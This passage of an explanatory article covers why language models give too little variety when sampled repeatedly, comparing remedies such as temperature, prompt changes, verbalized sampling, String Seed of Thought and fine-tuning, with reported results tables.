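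Repetition is sometimes useful. To find out whether a rule stops an assistant from bypassing a lock, researchers should change only the rule. Lim and Neo used the same 100 starting points with and without the rule, so they could attribute the difference to it. Bloom normally generates new scenarios each time, so Gupta and colleagues provide a static mode for tests that need identical prompts, and they ask users to publish their settings with any score.

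A test also doesn't have to match real use to estimate a real failure rate. Researchers can test the risky situation 500 times and ordinary ones 500 times, then weight the results by how often each occurs in real use. If the model fails in 40% of the risky cases and none of the others, and the real shares are 5% and 95%, the estimated failure rate is 2%. This method measures the failure rate in risky cases far more precisely than waiting for them to turn up by chance. However, researchers must know the real shares, which usually requires access to usage data, and weighting can't correct for a situation that nobody thought to include.

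## What restores the missing variety, and what does it cost?

Raising the temperature requires no new prompt or retraining, but the permitted maximum of 2 is too low to correct GPT-4o's answers on the 70/30 task. The model's scores for A and B differ by about 14, so producing a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17. At 2, B would still appear only about once in 1,100 calls.

No single temperature would suit every request either. Jang and colleagues measured gaps from 3.75 to more than 16, and one of their five-way targets would need a temperature of at least 56. Asking for a 70/30 split widened GPT-4o's gap between A and B to 14.75, from 6.5 when the prompt didn't mention probabilities. When they reversed the target to 30/70, the model switched from always answering A to always answering B, apparently because it used the percentages to choose the likelier answer.

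Raising the temperature to 17 wouldn't work even if a service allowed it, because the setting applies to every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are two valid answers and 100,000 other tokens that each score 30 below the top answer. At a temperature of 1, the model would almost never choose one of those other tokens, but at 17 it would give a valid answer less than once in 10,000 tries.

### Ten ways of asking

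Jang and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. They gave GPT-4o five target distributions and collected 200 answers for each target with each of ten prompts:

| What the prompt adds or asks for | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain request for one answer) | 0.52 |
| A report of the model's past answers and how far off they were | 0.47 |
| An apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
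| The report again, but about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| A warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| Twenty example draws | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| A sampling algorithm to follow | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| A probability for each option, with a program making the draws | 0.03 |

All eight prompts that ask for one draw fail. The warning made the answers worse for the target of 40/10/0/10/40, raising the distance from 0.60 to 0.78. Always giving the same one of the two most likely options would produce a distance of 0.60, so the model must often have given options that should have been rare or absent.

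The problem is clearest with the algorithm, in which the model writes down a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses the option whose range contains it. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 means A. All the numbers GPT-4o wrote for this task were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time. It followed the algorithm correctly, but its numbers weren't random enough. On two of the five-way targets, however, its answer matched its number only 20% and 37.5% of the time.

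### Why describing is easier than sampling

A model that gives the same answer every time can still be good at stating probabilities, because a question about probabilities has one correct answer. Ordinary software can then make the random draws. The remaining distance of 0.03 is no more than we would expect from sampling error, since a perfect sampler would average about 0.04 on these targets with 200 draws.

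In this test, though, the model only had to repeat probabilities that were already in the prompt. The survey experiment is better evidence that models contain information that their single answers leave out, because GPT-4o had to supply the percentages itself.

Lists work for a different reason. The model evidently lays out a balanced set rather than drawing items independently. When Jang and colleagues asked for a "list" of one item, the failure returned in full. With five items, every distance was 0.20 or less, and with 20 it was close to zero. The lists were also in nearly the same order each time, and those for a fair coin tended to alternate between heads and tails. When the model chose evenly among five numbers, its ten lists together contained each number exactly 40 times, which would happen less than once in 25,000 tries with real random draws. Such balance is useful for building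 a balanced dataset but wrong for a simulation in which chance is supposed to matter.

Newer models show the same contrast. Across GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three others, lists were never more than 0.05 from the target, while single draws missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests. Some models repeated the same answer much more than others. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 returned 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up only 11% of the time.

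### Verbalized sampling

A request for a joke has no fixed set of options to attach probabilities to. In verbalized sampling, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, the model therefore writes the options as well:

1. The prompt asks for several replies, usually five, each with a probability. It can ask for replies from the whole distribution or only for unlikely ones, for example with probabilities below 0.10.
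2. If the user needs only one reply, a program picks it at random, either giving each an equal chance or weighting them by their stated probabilities. The weights need rescaling, since five replies below 0.10 can't add up to 1.
3. The user repeats the request until there are enough replies.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the method works because different requests have different modes, or most typical replies. A model that always gives the most typical reply will tell the most typical joke when asked for one, but will give a varied set when asked for five jokes with their probabilities.

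In creative writing, the method increased variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests, as measured by embeddings. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement comes from asking for a list. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories.

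Verbalized sampling also recovers much of the variety that post-training removes. On poems, the 70-billion-parameter base model behind one Tülu 3 assistant had a variety score of 45.4%. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% when asked directly and about 30%, or two thirds of the base model's level, with verbalized sampling. Smaller models wrote worse poems when they had to produce several at once with probabilities. Larger models lost less quality and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as the smaller ones.

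#### Donations, mathematics problems and states

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by simulating 200 conversations from an earlier experiment in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. A model played the potential donor, writing several possible replies at each turn, and a program picked one. The distribution of final donations was closer to people's than with direct requests. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on real conversations from the experiment, although its replies were harder to read than people's. Simulating conversations this way is expensive because, with five candidates per turn, the program discards four.

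For synthetic data, they had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each method. A third model wrote the solutions, and they fine-tuned three small models on the results. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was:

| Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.8% |
| Requested one at a time | 30.6% |
| Requested as plain lists | 34.3% |
| Verbalized sampling | 36.1% |
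| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on questions requested one at a time made the models worse. Asking for a plain list of questions closed about two thirds of the gap between single requests and standard verbalized sampling, so again, much of the benefit comes from generating several questions together.

Direct requests for a US state mostly returned California and Texas. When asked for a distribution, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large public collection of pretraining text (KL divergence 0.12). Zhang and colleagues treat the RedPajama frequencies as the realistic reference. But a survey simulation needs states in proportion to their population, and a geography quiz should probably use all 50 equally often. Verbalized sampling may recover the frequencies a model learned from text, which can differ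 from those in the world.

#### Unusual answers have favourites too

Asking for something less typical can replace one prototypical answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the ordinary request. But 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, and the top three fruits made up 84%.

The low-probability version of verbalized sampling could have the same weakness, since different models may agree on what counts as an unlikely answer. Zhang and colleagues found that lower probability limits increased variety, but they measured variety within each model's replies, not between models. Someone who wants a thousand different fruits would do better to have a program pick from a list of fruits.

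### Randomness from a string

When a program can't make the draw, the model can produce its own randomness, but not as a single number. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) has the model write a random string of characters and then calculate its answer from the whole string.

Suppose the model should answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It writes the string "k7Q" (a real one would be longer), whose characters have the standard computer codes 107, 55 and 81. These add up to 243, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 10. Remainders from 0 to 6 mean A and from 7 to 9 mean B, so the answer is A. The models produced such methods themselves, and for uneven targets they often used a more complicated calculation in which each character's position also matters.

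A long string helps because biases in the individual characters largely cancel out. For an even choice among a prime number $M$ of options, Misaki and Akiba prove that the distance from the target, apart from the error due to a limited number of calls, is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from an even split if the model used only character $i$. For a coin toss in which each character's code is even 70% of the time, $d_i$ is 0.2. One character leaves the coin 0.2 away from fair, but ten leave it only 0.00005 away. This formula assumes independent characters, but a model's characters depend on one another. A second proof allows for this dependence, provided that no character becomes too predictable.

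Misaki and Akiba measured how far the answers were from the target distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The table shows the divergence for sets of 100 answers, multiplied by 1,000. The random-number generator doesn't score 0 because 100 random draws rarely match the target exactly.

| Target | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, string | DeepSeek-R1, plain | DeepSeek-R1, string | Random-number generator |
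|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 15.6 | 4.4 | 36.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 30/70 coin | 117.3 | 9.6 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Even choice of three | 60.6 | 7.1 | 106.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Uneven choice of nine | 290.3 | 34.2 | 138.2 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, comes close to real random draws. The method also worked in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The model's average score stayed near zero with the string, the expected score for random play, but it lost more often than it won when simply told to play randomly.

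The string's advantage is smaller for open-ended requests. On NoveltyBench, a test that counts meaningfully different replies, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 4.70 different replies out of eight at its usual temperature of 0.6, and 6.19 with the string. Raising the temperature to 1.0 alone gave 5.57, which is more than half of the string's gain. The higher temperature also scored slightly better on a measure that combines variety with quality (6.03, against 5.92 for the string). Raising the temperature is therefore worth trying for longer replies, even though it can't make a model's coin tosses fair.

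The string adds text to every answer, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong. A model can also use only the first character, which brings back the bias in how it chooses that character. The randomness still comes from decoding, so at a temperature of 0 the model would write the same string in every new call.

### Training models to sample

All these methods leave the model's probabilities unchanged. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) changed them by fine-tuning 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a stated mathematical distribution. They trained on 24 types of distribution and kept 12 others for testing.

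They compared two kinds of training. One gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. To choose evenly from 1 to 20, a model that writes one digit at a time should begin with a 1 with a probability of 55%, because 11 of the 20 numbers start with 1. After that 1, it should either stop or add any one of the ten digits, each with a probability of 1/11. The other method is ordinary SFT on numbers drawn from the target distribution. Each example contains only one draw, so this method used about ten times as many training steps.

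Both training methods worked about equally well. On the new types of distribution, the typical error fell to between a half and a quarter of its original size. Adjusting the original models' temperature generally couldn't match this. Even when Baldelli and colleagues chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, only the smallest original model beat both of its trained versions.

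More surprisingly, training on numbers also changed how models answered in words. Gemma 3 27B's four most common cities made up 74% of its answers before training, 15% after the first method and 24% after the second. The table shows four models before and after training with exact probabilities. The first measure is the average share of different answers among 100 replies to the same open-ended request, such as naming an animal. The second is NoveltyBench's combined score for variety and quality, and the third summarises five tests of general ability.

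| Model | Different answers | Variety and quality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 11% → 49% | 3.39 → 4.10 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6% → 40% | 2.27 → 2.86 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36% → 73% | 3.79 → 2.18 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% → 19% | 3.39 → 3.13 | 0.48 → 0.46 |

GPT-OSS 20B gave twice as many different answers, but its replies became so much worse that the combined score fell. Llama's answers became less varied. Across the 12 models, the clearest loss was on school mathematics problems. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers may have taught the models to answer without enough reasoning, but they did not test this explanation. After training with exact probabilities, seven models also wrote a smaller share of usable multiple-choice questions.

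Mixing these examples into normal post-training might avoid some of this damage, but the experiments only added them at the end. Jang and colleagues propose two related changes that they did not try. One is to reward groups of answers instead of single ones, so that repeating one good answer no longer earns the maximum reward. The other is to test models on repeated calls.

### Training on human answers

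Training on mathematical distributions can teach a model to follow a stated probability, but the model needs data from people to learn how many of them hold a particular opinion. When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on three large surveys, the typical total variation distance from people's answers fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The models therefore came closer to people in how often they gave each answer, not only in how often two answers agreed.

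These figures include people whose answers were in the training data. For respondents who played no part in training or in monitoring it, the distance fell from 0.38–0.80 to 0.19–0.28. Some of the remaining distance is noise, because many of these comparisons involve only a handful of people, too few to show a group's true distribution.

Testing a model on held-out people doesn't show whether it can predict answers to a question that nobody has been asked. Skobelev and colleagues cite a benchmark by Xie and colleagues in which fine-tuning one model on 1,000 records made its simulated data more realistic on surveys outside the training set. This is encouraging, but it is a result for a single model. The main drawback is the need for human data. Training on a small set can make the results worse, and a researcher who already has thousands of answers to a question may not need a simulation.

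### Choosing a remedy for each use

The simplest way to estimate a population's answers is to ask the model for the whole distribution. Jang and colleagues confirmed that this is more accurate than pooling answers from personas, using 24 further survey questions with two to four options. Three small models' estimates were 0.18 to 0.20 from the real answers when the models described the distribution, and 0.25 to 0.36 away when researchers pooled persona answers. But for a new population with no human data, nobody can check whether the description is right.

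A simulation with separate agents already needs an individual answer from each one, so varying the prompt between them costs nothing extra. In a test on 13 survey questions, changing the order of the options produced 60% of the improvement, changing the wording produced 56%, and doing both produced nearly all of it. Open-ended questions have no options to reorder, but rewording still helps. When Qwen3 8B simulated Americans naming their home city, using ten different wordings raised the variety from the equivalent of about 1.5 equally likely cities to about 11.

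That result doesn't show whether the additional cities are the right ones, but the survey answers are somewhat reassuring. With varied prompts, the distance between Qwen3 8B's pooled answers and the distribution the model itself described fell from 0.51 to 0.29. The pooled answers ended up closer to that distribution than to an even split, which was 0.36 away. The new variety therefore reflects information in the model about opinions, but varied prompts can't supply an opinion that the model leaves out.

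If researchers know how a trait varies among people, a program can draw a value for each agent and put it in the persona. In a simulated protest, for example, it could assign each agent a threshold for joining in. The program should draw each lasting trait once and store it, because an agent that drew a new political opinion every turn would not behave like any real person, even if the population looked varied. String Seed of Thought suits choices that should change from turn to turn, such as moves in a game.

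For a varied dataset, verbalized sampling works best with a program that counts what the model has already produced, as in the experiment with character names. The program can also set quotas, so that a safety test contains 50 examples of a rare situation even if the model would seldom write one unprompted. Baldelli and colleagues recommend an ordinary random-number generator whenever someone can write down the distribution, because it uses less compute and is exact. Their training is meant for cases with too many valid answers to list.

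More variety isn't always an improvement. The two Qwen models already wrote more varied programs than people did, so any of the prompts above would probably have moved them further from the human level.
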